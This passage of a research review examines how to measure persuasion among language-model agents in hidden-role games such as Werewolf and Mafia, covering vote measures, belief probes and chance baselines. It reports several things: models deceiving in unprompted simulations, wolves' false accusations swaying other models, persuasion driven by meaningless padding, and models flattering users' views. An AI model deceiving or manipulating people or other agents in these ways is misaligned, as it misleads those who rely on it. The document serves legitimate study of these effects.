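The negative score that Llama 3.3 70B received in Bauer's main experiment is partly a result of how Bauer prompted it. By default, the models had to reason step by step before each action and kept a memory of their earlier thoughts. When Bauer removed both, Llama's impact as a fascist was +0.024 and it won 55% of its games in that role, close to the 58% that people won against each other. Adding back only the step-by-step reasoning cut its win rate to 32% and turned its impact score negative. A strategy guide written for human players also cut its win rate by about 21 points.

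Reluctance to lie is a weaker explanation. Bauer's prompt told fascists to act like liberals and said that they could lie, though a model might still hold back because of its training. Mittal's werewolves, however, did lie. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that didn't mention deception, and classed 19–29% of their messages as deceptive. Agents with fully aligned goals had the highest rate, though they would seem to have the least to gain from deceiving each other. The label probably covers more than lies told for advantage, but the result still makes it hard to argue that current models generally avoid deception.

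None of the three studies can rule out that the listeners caused the poor results, and newer results suggest that the choice of listener makes a large difference. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports persuasion effects for pairs of models, with about 80 trials for most pairs. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the listener, the effects for Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 ranged from +0.11 to +0.39. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the listener, their effects ranged from −0.50 to −0.26, so someone who had tested them only on Sonnet 4.6 would have called all four poor persuaders.

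The choice of models may also help explain the poor results. All three studies used models well behind the frontier of late 2026, and Bauer (2025) had already written up the Secret Hitler work as a master's thesis in November 2025. Only Huang and Xiao tried a stronger persuader against the same listeners. When they had Claude Sonnet 5 play the mafia and kept Claude Haiku 4.5 as the citizens, the citizens' win rate fell by 22 percentage points. The test covered only 30 games, so the true drop could be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. Sonnet 5 also chose the mafia's votes and night-time victims, so better persuasion may account for only part of the drop.

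## What counts as a changed vote

Studies that find models swaying groups have mostly counted votes and answers, while those that cast doubt on this have relied more on games won and players removed. These measures can give different results for the same discussion, because a persuader may change several votes and still lose the game, or win it without changing any. The table lists the main measures from coarsest to finest.

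| Measure | Definition | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Game won | The persuader's side wins | Luck and moves other than talk also decide games |
| Pushed player eliminated | The group votes out the player the persuader argued against | One changed vote can decide it, and several can leave it the same |
| Share of ballots | Listeners' votes for the pushed option, divided by all their votes | It includes listeners who agreed all along |
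| Switched ballots | Listeners who vote for something else first and for the pushed option second | Models often change their answers without persuasion |
| Change in private belief | A belief probe after the persuasion, minus one before it | A belief can move without changing the vote, and the probe may influence the answer |

### Games, eliminations and ballots

Single games are very noisy. When He and colleagues played Survivor twice from the same starting deal, with discussion both times, the winner changed in 73% of deals. If winners were chosen at random from the six players, the winner would change in 83% of deals. One win is therefore weak evidence of skill, and even weaker evidence that the winner persuaded anyone.

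Playing more games reduces the noise but doesn't separate the effect of talk from the effect of the rest of play. In Resistance, a hidden-role game where players vote on who goes on missions and spies try to sabotage them, the spies won 59% of games with discussion and 70% without it. As with the killers in *Hoodwinked*, some spies may still have changed votes while discussion helped the other side more.

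Eliminations reflect votes more directly, but they depend on a threshold. If three of six players vote against someone and the other three votes are split among other players, that player leaves in Survivor but stays in Dead Last, which requires a strict majority. The persuader may have changed the same number of votes in both games. A fourth vote would change the result only in Dead Last.

The share of ballots has no threshold, so it is better for comparing persuaders. However, a listener who already agreed adds as much to it as one who changed sides. The 65% of votes that followed calls in Survivor and Dead Last had the same problem.

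### Counting switched ballots

The obvious way to detect a changed vote is to have the group vote before and after a discussion. Debates between models already work this way. In the board game Diplomacy, researchers can compare the moves a player planned before a conversation with the moves it made afterward.

Models can change their votes even when the experimenter has changed nothing. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, the control replays left every message as the speaker wrote it, yet 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. That figure includes more than noise in the voting itself, because the replays also regenerated the rest of the day's discussion.

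*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gives a more direct estimate for debates. In runs with GPT-4o on exam questions, models changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing their peers' answers. Of those answers, 1,342 also changed when the models reconsidered them alone, though not always to the same new answer. Only 960 met a strict definition of conformity, in which the model keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing it. Counting every switch as conformity would have given a total about two and a half times as high.

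A model's second vote can also depend on whether it can see its first. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, had a model complete a factual statement and then showed it three scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, adopted the wrong answer 8% of the time when its own earlier answer was still in view and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. The peers were equally insistent in both versions, so a study that counts changed votes has to report what the models could see of their first votes.

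### Persuasion, remain and other rates

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three rates that together account for every listener who initially disagrees with the persuader. Let S be the set of trials, y_B the listener's original answer, y_A the answer the persuader argues for, and ŷ the listener's final answer. I(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

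Persuasion rate: PR = (1/|S|) × sum of I(ŷ = y_A)

Remain rate: RR = (1/|S|) × sum of I(ŷ = y_B)

Other rate: OR = 1 − (PR + RR)

The other rate covers listeners who move to a third answer or give no valid one. They give up their original answer without accepting the persuader's, which can still matter a lot in a vote.

Suppose ten listeners vote to remove one of three suspects, Ann, Ben or Cal. The suspect with the most votes leaves. The persuader has no vote and argues for removing Ann.

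| Number of listeners | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann | Ann |
| 1 | Ann | Cal |
| 1 | Ben | Ann |
| 3 | Ben | Ben |
| 1 | Ben | Cal |
| 1 | Cal | Cal |

On the first vote, Ben would leave with five votes to Ann's four. On the second, Ann leaves with four votes, while Ben and Cal have three each. By the elimination measure, the persuader succeeded completely. But Ann's share of the ballots is 40% both times, and Ann leaves because some of the votes against Ben went to other players. Of the six listeners who started with someone else, one switched to Ann, four stayed and one moved to Cal, so the persuasion rate is 17%, the remain rate 67% and the other rate 17%.

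The three rates also leave out the listener who switched from Ann to Cal, because they cover only listeners who disagreed at the start. A persuader who wins over one opponent and loses one supporter gains no net votes but still has a positive persuasion rate.

A persuader can also change several votes without changing who is eliminated. Suppose Ben starts with eight votes and Ann and Cal with one each. A persuader who moves three of Ben's voters to Ann has a persuasion rate of 33%, about twice the rate in the previous example, and raises Ann's share from 10% to 40%. Ben is still eliminated, by five votes to four, so a study that counted eliminations would record a failure.

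In their experiments on exam questions, Zhao and colleagues counted only questions that the listener had answered correctly at first. They always put the correct answer at option A and had the persuader argue for option D. When they swapped the two positions, the differences between models persisted but the rates changed, so the rates depend partly on the positions of the answers.

For opinions, the listener could support a claim, oppose it or stay neutral, and the persuader tried to move the listener by one step. A listener who went from opposing a claim to neutral therefore counted as fully persuaded, though in a real vote that listener would be abstaining. The models were easier to persuade on opinions than on facts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a right answer, but the smaller step may also have contributed.

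They also used a graded measure, the normalised change, for opinions on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). When the persuader argues for 5, a listener who moves up from E₀ to E scores (E − E₀)/(5 − E₀), and one who moves down scores (E − E₀)/(E₀ − 1). A listener who moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, while one who moves from 4 to 5 scores 1 despite moving half as far. The measure records partial persuasion and backfiring, but it favours persuaders whose listeners already nearly agree.

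### What listeners privately believe

A belief probe can record a shift that is too small to change a vote. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* is the most detailed study of this kind in Werewolf. The researchers had seven open models play 200 games with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which a player hinted that another player was a wolf or directly accused them. Its labels matched the human annotators' labels on 144 of the 150 messages checked.

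For each message, the model under test took the place of one or two surviving players on the villagers' side. It read the game as each player had seen it and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly villager) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the message and reported how far each rating had shifted, again from −3 to +3. The researchers tested 29 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 40 configurations.

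| Shift in suspicion of the accused | Villager speaking | Wolf speaking |
|---|---|---|
| After a hint | +0.49 | +0.30 |
| After a direct accusation | +0.98 | +0.74 |
| When the observer already trusted the speaker | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| When the observer was neutral about the speaker | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| When the observer already distrusted the speaker | +0.33 | +0.14 |

A wolf's direct accusation had about three quarters of the effect of a villager's. Once an observer trusted the speaker, the speaker's real role made no difference. Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for wolves. By contrast, the eight-player Werewolf study suggested that leading the accusations draws scrutiny.

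Larger models were better at using distrust. In models with at least 30 billion parameters, an accusation from a distrusted wolf slightly lowered suspicion of the accused (−0.12), while in the smallest models it still raised suspicion (+0.30).

The researchers also ran a smaller test on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After a wolf's direct accusation, these models became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.13) and more suspicious of the wolf (+0.50). They still followed trusted wolves by 0.81 points, compared with 0.63 for trusted villagers. A wolf facing stronger listeners therefore mainly needs to gain their trust before making the accusation.

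The design's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is anchoring. The model sees its earlier rating when it reports the shift, which may keep its new answer close to it. They chose this method because a model that rates the players from scratch may reassess the whole game instead of reacting to the one message. They have not yet compared the two methods. Asking for a shift may also encourage a model to report one, though zero was the most common answer. Testing the model with a message that accuses nobody would show how large this effect is.

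Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the vote changed. An observer who moves from −2 to −1 still thinks the accused is probably innocent, while one who moves from 0 to +1 may now vote against them. An average shift of 0.74 could therefore change many votes or none, depending on where the observers started.

How well beliefs predict votes also depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asked models 16 questions about each of 500 Werewolf situations, including how likely a player was to be the werewolf and whether the model would vote that player out. It inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used that number to predict the others. Across Werewolf and two other tasks, the predictions for highly capable models ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time. Those models came close to voting by a fixed threshold of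 belief, while weaker models followed their beliefs only loosely.

Probes should therefore predict how strong models vote fairly well, and how the small open models in the accusation study vote less well. But the voting questions were hypothetical, so the models had no reason to side with the majority for safety.

### Shifts that never reach the conversation

Probes also find changes that a transcript doesn't show. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers at UCLA and Salesforce placed models in five simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent, or two on opposite sides, argued about a policy statement for ten rounds, while the others could post, comment, repost or do nothing. The researchers did 4,400 runs, covering 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

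After each round, every listener answered a question with seven options running from disagreement to agreement. The researchers read the probability the model gave each option and combined them into one belief score:

b = sum over k from 1 to 7 of p_k × (k − 1)/6

Here p_k is the probability of option k. A listener split evenly between option 4, which is neutral, and option 6 scores 0.67. The score can show a listener becoming less certain before its preferred option changes.

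With one persuader, 53% of GPT-4o's listeners ended in favour of the statement after moving at least 0.10 towards it. But across the experiment, only 0.18% of listeners' messages stated a reversal, and 12.4% stated a softening. The first figure is per listener and the others are per message, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, if each listener wrote one message a round and those who announced a reversal did so only once, fewer than 2% of listeners would have announced one.

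Listeners also seemed to pass the persuasion on to one another. The researchers counted how often each listener saw a persuader's own posts and how often it saw another listener relay the same position, then related both counts to the listener's next change in belief. With two persuaders, direct exposure was associated with movement towards the persuader in all four models. Over a whole run, this movement totalled about 0.16–0.26 for the side in favour and 0.22–0.32 for the side against. Relayed posts from the side against added another 0.015–0.053.

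The evidence for relays is weaker than the title suggests. Relays of the position in favour had a clear effect in only two of the four models. With a single persuader, beliefs changed, but neither direct nor relayed exposure was consistently associated with the changes. The researchers describe these figures as associations because they did not randomly assign who saw what. Each listener's instructions also included a description of its current belief, so recording a shift may have helped it last.

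*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between private answers and public statements in factual discussions. Ten copies of a model discussed a question for 16 rounds, and none, one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, a belief probe recorded every listener's own answer. The study covered six models and three sets of questions.

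By the end, 0.6% of listeners privately gave the false answer when nobody had argued for it, compared with 44.8% with one persuader and 60.5% with three. With three persuaders, listeners privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in 19.7%. Some of this gap may come from labelling errors, because an implicit endorsement in a chat is easier to miss than a one-sentence answer.

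A listener asked for its answer might also have summarised the discussion instead of giving its own view. To check this, Huang and colleagues went back to the saved conversations and asked listeners specifically for their own view. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false, so most of the shift was in the listeners' own answers. When they instead asked what the group had concluded, 13.7% of answers named the false claim even though the listener still held the true one.

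In these groups, a listener's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when no other listener had adopted it to 66% when five or more had. Listeners may have persuaded each other, but an unusually convincing false answer would produce the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues tested relays more directly by having one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. Relayed persuasion worked, but how well it worked depended on the model that relayed it. In one chain on factual questions, the persuasion rate fell from 54.2% when the first model addressed the third directly to 19.6% when a weaker model passed the argument on. In a chain on opinions, the rate rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.5%.

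Ni and Zou found the opposite gap, in which a model's stated answer changes but its internal activations still represent a step toward the original one. Their questions had an unstated middle step, such as the country in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". When a model adopted its peers' wrong answer, they looked for the original middle step, here Spain, in its activations. In three of the four models, it was still detectable well above the level of an unrelated control word. With the model's earlier answer hidden, this was true of all four. Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it, but if we counted only switched answers, we would class these models as fully persuaded.

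The two results may differ because of who applied the pressure. Ni and Zou's peers were unanimous, while Huang and colleagues' persuaders made up at most three in ten of the group. Huang and colleagues point out that in human groups, majorities tend to produce public agreement without private change, and persistent minorities do the reverse. If the same holds for models, researchers should use a private probe to approximate a secret vote and a public statement to approximate a show of hands.

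### Manipulation or learning

One way to tell manipulation from learning is to remove the reasons from a message and see whether it still persuades. Zhao and colleagues did this with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the listener. Hunyuan's argument alone had a persuasion rate of 46.3%, which rose to 65.8% when Qwen could also read Hunyuan's step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers then replaced that reasoning with other text of the same length. The rate was 62.3% with meaningless padding, 61.6% with random words and symbols, and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated. Most of the 20-point gain evidently didn't come from reasons the listener could have weighed. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning about the same question cut the rate to 32.4%. The test used only one pair of small models. It also kept the original argument in place throughout, so it applies only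 to what the extra reasoning added.

For political questions, which may have no right answer, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. The idea is that people who disagree about policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

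The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. Each person talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. This relationship was statistically significant for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01) and the other political questions (p = 0.02), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual views moved by an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot questions and 0.94 on the other political questions.

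The polls also brought people's views closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After people talked to a model, their views were slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group, and the partisan gap stayed about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than a person with opposing views would.

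The researchers also raise several objections to their own standard. Experts have to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, so the process cannot be free of bias. Its ideal of fair influence comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might inform people better than a poll does but score badly on the benchmark because it moved them in a different direction. The most important objection for manipulation is that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by very different means.

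This last objection seems decisive against using the benchmark to detect manipulation in a particular vote. A model could lie in favour of a proposal that careful discussion would also have favoured, and it would still do well in the comparison. The benchmark is better suited to finding broad political slant across many questions. It also tested models in private conversations, as discussion partners with no side to push, so it can't show how they would behave when trying to persuade people in a group.

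Hidden-role games allow a more direct test, because a wolf who accuses a villager knows the charge is false. In the Werewolf accusation study, false accusations and hints from wolves the observer trusted raised suspicion of the accused by 0.97 points. When trusted villagers wrongly accused another villager, presumably by mistake in most cases, suspicion rose by 0.96. The effects on listeners were almost identical, so only the speaker's knowledge distinguishes manipulation from honest error here.

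## What random voting would produce

In Werewolf, some votes hit a wolf even when nobody knows who the wolves are. The chance baseline measures how much of a result random voting would produce. Researchers can usually calculate it from the rules without running another game. But several random rates can apply to the same vote, and using the wrong one can create a false effect or hide a real one.

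### Votes and eliminations

If n players are alive and each must vote for someone else, a random voter picks each of the other players with probability 1/(n − 1). With six players, that probability is 20%, the chance baseline from the earlier example.

Now suppose m of the players are wolves. A villager has n − 1 possible targets, m of them wolves, so a random vote hits a wolf with probability m/(n − 1). A wolf voting at random can hit only its partners, with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1). Adding up the n − m villagers and the m wolves gives

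expected votes on wolves = (n − m) × m/(n − 1) + m × (m − 1)/(n − 1) = m

so wolves receive a share m/n of all the ballots. If somebody has to leave and ties break at random, the chance that a wolf leaves is also m/n, because random voting puts every player at the same risk.

With six players, two of them wolves, a villager who votes at random among the other five picks a wolf 2/5 (40%) of the time, while a random elimination from all six removes a wolf 2/6 (33%) of the time. A researcher who compared villagers' votes with the 33% would wrongly conclude that villagers who were guessing did 7 percentage points better than chance.

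The baseline also changes during a game. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on *Among Us* in which five crewmates and two impostors vote without discussion. At the start, a crewmate voting at random would pick an impostor 2/6 or 33% of the time. The six models in the league averaged 29.9%, which the researchers describe as near random. But the chance rate rises to 40% when one crewmate has gone and 50% when two have, and it falls to 20% if the first to leave is an impostor. Impostors won about 93% of these games, so rising rates were probably more common, and the models may have voted further below chance than the comparison with 33% suggests. Votes based on superficial cues, such as a player's erratic movement, were right 43.9% of the time, which is above chance with all seven players alive but below it once two crewmates have gone.

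### Wolves who spare each other

Wolves know who their partners are, so they have no reason to vote at random among all the other players. Suppose the wolves in the six-player game vote randomly among the four villagers, while each villager votes randomly among the other five players. The villagers still cast 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 votes for wolves on average, but the wolves now cast none. Even with no discussion, the expected share of votes for wolves falls from 33% to 1.6/6, or 27%.

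Eliminations change even more. Counting every possible combination of ballots, with ties broken at random, gives these rates:

| How the two wolves vote | Ballots on wolves | Chance that a wolf leaves |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all other players | 33% | 33% |
| At random among villagers | 27% | 22% |
| Together, for one villager chosen at random | 27% | 14% |

In the last row, the wolves more than halve their risk by agreeing on a target, which the rules let them do at night. A reader who compares their survival with the 33% might wrongly conclude that they had persuaded other players not to vote for them.

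Strong models rarely vote against their partners. In the Mafia games that Huang and Xiao ran without discussion, mafia members cast 0.61% of their ballots against a partner, where random voting would give 16.1%. When GPT-5-mini played the wolves in SocialGym, none of its 58 votes went to its partner. Any measure of how well wolves persuade must therefore exclude their own ballots. The villagers' ballots are a cleaner measure because their chance rate stays at m/(n − 1) however the wolves vote.

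### The player with the most votes

Random voting also produces apparent agreement. With three players, each voter has two possible targets, which makes eight combinations of ballots. In two of them, everyone receives one vote. In the other six, somebody receives two of the three votes. The expected share for the player with the most votes is therefore

(6/8 × 2/3) + (2/8 × 1/3) = 7/12, or 58%

although each player averages only 33%. The gap persists in larger groups:

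| Players | Average share of ballots per player | Expected share for the player with the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 51% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
| 6 | 17% | 39% |

The last column is the right comparison for the player who leaves, and He and colleagues simulated the same kind of random figure for Survivor. The average share is the right comparison only when something other than the votes singles out the player, such as an earlier call to vote against that player.

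A similar problem arises when a researcher starts from the result and searches the transcript for whoever argued for it. In a group where everyone accuses someone, at least one speaker will often have named the player who was voted out, even if the voters ignored all the speeches.

### Whole games played at random

In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed how random eliminations affect a whole game of Mafia. They showed that random elimination is the citizens' best strategy when nobody can investigate other players' roles. In their scheme, all R players simultaneously announce a number from 0 to R − 1. The remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by R determines which player every citizen votes for. The choice is random if at least one player picks their number at random, and the mafia's votes can't change the result as long as citizens are in the majority.

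The citizens can't do better than random voting because mafia members can behave exactly like citizens in public, and then no rule for choosing a target can single them out. This assumes that players give nothing away by how they talk. When a group of models beats chance in a game without an investigator, some of the mafia must have behaved differently from the citizens. In Huang and Xiao's first games, for example, mafia members failed to announce that they were citizens.

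Braverman and colleagues also found that, without detectives, the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is on the order of the square root of the number of players. With even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed fraction of the players for the chances to be comparable. Most versions of Werewolf include a seer, so their villagers ought to beat random voting comfortably.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived exact winning chances for random play. Each day the group removes a random player, and each night the mafia kills a citizen. If w(n, m) is the chance that the mafia wins from n players with m mafia members, then

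w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1)

with w = 0 when no mafia members remain and w = 1 when they outnumber the citizens. The first term covers days when a citizen leaves and the second covers days when a mafia member does. Migdał solved this recurrence in closed form. Another paper, *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008), had earlier given nearly tight bounds on the same chance.

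With six players and two mafia members, the formula gives the mafia a 62.5% chance of winning. If the mafia wins as soon as the two sides are equal in number, as in many studies of models, the chance rises to 91.7%. Adding citizens can also help the mafia. One mafia member in a group of four wins 37.5% of the time, but adding five more citizens raises this to 40.6%, because an odd total favours the mafia. Readers can therefore infer little about persuasion from a win rate unless they know the random rate for the same rules and group size.

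Ibraheem and colleagues noticed that the mafia won about 67% of their games among people, twice as often as the bystanders. Most of these games had about ten players, two of them mafia, and the mafia won once they equaled the bystanders in number. With random eliminations, the mafia would win about 70% of such games if they opened at night. The two-to-one record is therefore not evidence that mafia members were good at persuading people.

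The voting rule also affects how often villagers win. In the simulations by Bailis and colleagues, villagers without information won only 1.2% of games. If a random player had to leave each day, villagers in a game of that size would win about 23%, ignoring the doctor's protection. The gap is probably due to their rule that exiling anyone requires a majority. When seven players vote at random, one of them receives a majority only about 6% of the time, so the village rarely removes anyone while the wolves kill every night.

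### The tilt

Migdał suggested that departures from the random model might reveal something about manipulation and deception in real games. Huang and Xiao turned the idea into a measure, the tilt, written θ. If q is the chance that a day's vote removes a mafia member, then

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A tilt of zero means that the group does as well as random elimination. A positive tilt means that it finds the mafia more often, and a negative one means that it finds them less often. In other words, the group multiplies the random odds by e^θ.

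For example, in a group of 46 players with 5 mafia members, a random elimination hits a mafia member 5/46 or 10.9% of the time, which is odds of 5/41, or 0.122. Huang and Xiao found a difference in tilt of 0.62 between talking and silent groups of this size. If a single group had a tilt of 0.62, its odds would be 1.86 times higher than random, or 0.227, which is a hit rate of 18.5%. The same tilt in a group of six with two mafia members would raise the hit rate from 33% to 48%.

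Huang and Xiao estimate the tilt by finding the θ at which the expected number of hits, summed over every day's vote in a set of games, equals the actual number. Each vote has its own m/n, based on the players alive at the time, so the estimate accounts for the changing baseline.

Small tilts matter more in large groups because the advantage builds up over many votes. When the tilt is near zero, raising it by 0.1 adds about 5 percentage points to the citizens' win rate with 16 players and 3 mafia members, and about 8 points with 100 players and 7 mafia members.

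Using a single tilt assumes that the group has the same advantage every day. In one set of games with 70 players, where each player read 12 statements a day, the citizens won 18 of 40 games (45%), 23 percentage points more than the overall tilt predicted. They voted worse than chance early on and much better near the end, when each vote counted for more.

The tilt also describes the group's decisions rather than any one player's influence. In the six-player example, wolves who all vote for the same villager produce a tilt of about −1.1 even though nobody speaks. So Huang and Xiao compare sets of games played under different rules instead of treating the tilt of any single set as the value of talking.

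### Votes on wolves in SocialGym

In 270 games of six-player Werewolf, He and colleagues measured how often villagers voted for a wolf. One model played the whole village side, including a seer and a witch, while another played both wolves. For each vote, the researchers calculated the chance that a random pick among the other living players would be a wolf.

| Model | Village votes | On a wolf | Chance | First day | Second day | Wolves' votes on their partner |
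|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 149 | 67% | 42% | 67% | 68% | 8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 147 | 65% | 41% | 60% | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% | 9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 160 | 59% | 40% | 55% | 62% | 13% |
| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 119 | 37% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 1% |
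| Qwen2.5-3B | 120 | 35% | 43% | 38% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% | 36% |

The six larger models beat chance by 19 to 38 points, and all voted at least slightly better on the second day than on the first. He and colleagues attribute the improvement in the two strongest models to the seer's inspections and the earlier votes. The margin over chance therefore reflects both skill at judging people and the use of hard information.

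Qwen3-1.7B scored 16%, far below the 43% expected by chance. Persuasion by the wolves, which were often stronger models, could explain the gap, but so could votes for dead players. Those votes counted as misses, while the chance rate assumes that every vote goes to a living player. The smallest models also made the most moves that the game engine couldn't use as written. A model that loses track of who is alive will score below chance even if nobody misleads it, so valid and invalid votes need to be separated before the low score can be attributed to persuasion.

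Good voting in Werewolf doesn't guarantee good voting in other games. In Insider, where a random vote has a 25% chance of finding the hidden player, GPT-5-mini found them with only 27% of its votes and Qwen3-1.7B with 75%. Only GPT-4o was reliably better than chance in all six hidden-role games.

### Testing an excess over chance

He and colleagues call a model reliably better than chance when the whole 95% Wilson interval around its rate lies above the baseline. The interval is a range of true rates compatible with the observed votes, and it works better for percentages than the usual plus or minus two standard errors. GPT-5-mini's rate in Werewolf was 77% of 151 votes, which gives an interval of about 70% to 83%, well above its baseline of 39%. Gemma3-4B's rate was 36% of 137 votes, and its interval of about 28% to 44% includes its baseline of 42%.

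These intervals treat each vote as separate evidence, but voters in the same game hear the same speeches and often follow each other. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, a single player received at least 75% of the votes on about 13–14% of days, which random voting would almost never produce in their larger groups. These landslides were about equally common whether players wrote their statements simultaneously or took turns. With simultaneous statements, the player targeted was a mafia member 2.53 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 1.08 times when players took turns, so a nearly unanimous vote can be about as accurate as a random one.

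In an invented example, five villagers each cast one vote in each of 20 games, and 60 of the 100 votes hit a wolf, against a chance rate of 40%. If the votes are independent, the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the villagers clearly beat chance. But if the five villagers always vote together, all hitting a wolf in 12 games and all missing in the other 8, there are only 20 independent observations. The standard error rises to 11 points, and the 95% interval, about 39% to 81%, includes the chance rate.

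Most real cases fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that adjusts for how far scores within a group, or cluster, move together:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/N²) × sum over games of the sum over pairs i ≠ j of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of votes, s is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and s̄ is the overall hit rate. The inner sum includes each pair of votes from the same game twice, once in each order. Pairs in which both votes are hits or both are misses increase the error. In the invented example, the formula gives exactly the 11 points.

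A rougher method is to divide the number of votes by the design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the average number of votes per game and ρ is the correlation between votes in the same game. *GYROval* (2026), a study of models' cultural values, uses the design effect to explain why pooling repeated measurements overstates the evidence. With five votes per game and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 150 votes provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

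SocialGym's finding that the six larger models beat chance in Werewolf doesn't depend on treating the votes as independent. Each model played the village side in 27 games. In the worst case, where all the votes in a game count as one observation, the Wilson interval for Gemma3-12B runs from about 40.5% to 75%, so its lower end is still just above the model's chance rate of 40%. The five models above it in the table beat their chance rates by more.

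Another way to handle dependence is to resample whole games. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws entire clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to find how much the result varies. Huang and Xiao calculated their intervals this way, resampling games 2,000 times. The method preserves any tendency of voters to copy each other within a game.

None of these corrections works well with very few games. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters and warns that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate may have a rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard intervals fail in small samples, including clustered ones, and proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

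Testing ten models in six games makes 60 comparisons with chance. Even if every model were guessing, one or two of those comparisons would probably appear to show a model reliably beating chance. *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. The correction has to cover every comparison, including those a researcher doesn't report.

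### Comparing games with different baselines

An excess of 20 points means something different when chance is 10% than when it is 70%. A common adjustment divides the excess by the largest possible excess:

(p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the observed rate and c is the chance rate. The result is 0 at chance and 1 when every vote is right. If voters know the answer in some fraction of cases and guess at random in the rest, the formula gives that fraction. GPT-5-mini scores (0.77 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) = 0.62 in Werewolf. In Chameleon, another hidden-role game, it hits 82% with a chance rate of 25%, which gives 0.76. The raw rates differ by only 5 points, but the gap is wider once the baselines come into it.

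The adjustment also matters when groups differ slightly in size. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and named two suspects. At least one of the two was a mafia member in 52.3% of the transcripts from games between models and 58.6% of those from games between people. The games between people had slightly fewer players on average, so random guessing would succeed in 40.3% of them, compared with 37.8% of the models' games. Subtracting these baselines shrinks the gap from 6.4 points to 3.8. The rescaled scores are 0.23 for the models' games and 0.31 for the people's.

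The remaining gap could easily be noise. Kao and colleagues made multiple transcripts from the same game by cutting it off after different days, so their 198 transcripts come from only 63 games. Even if the transcripts were independent, the 95% interval for the raw gap would run from about −8 to +20 points.

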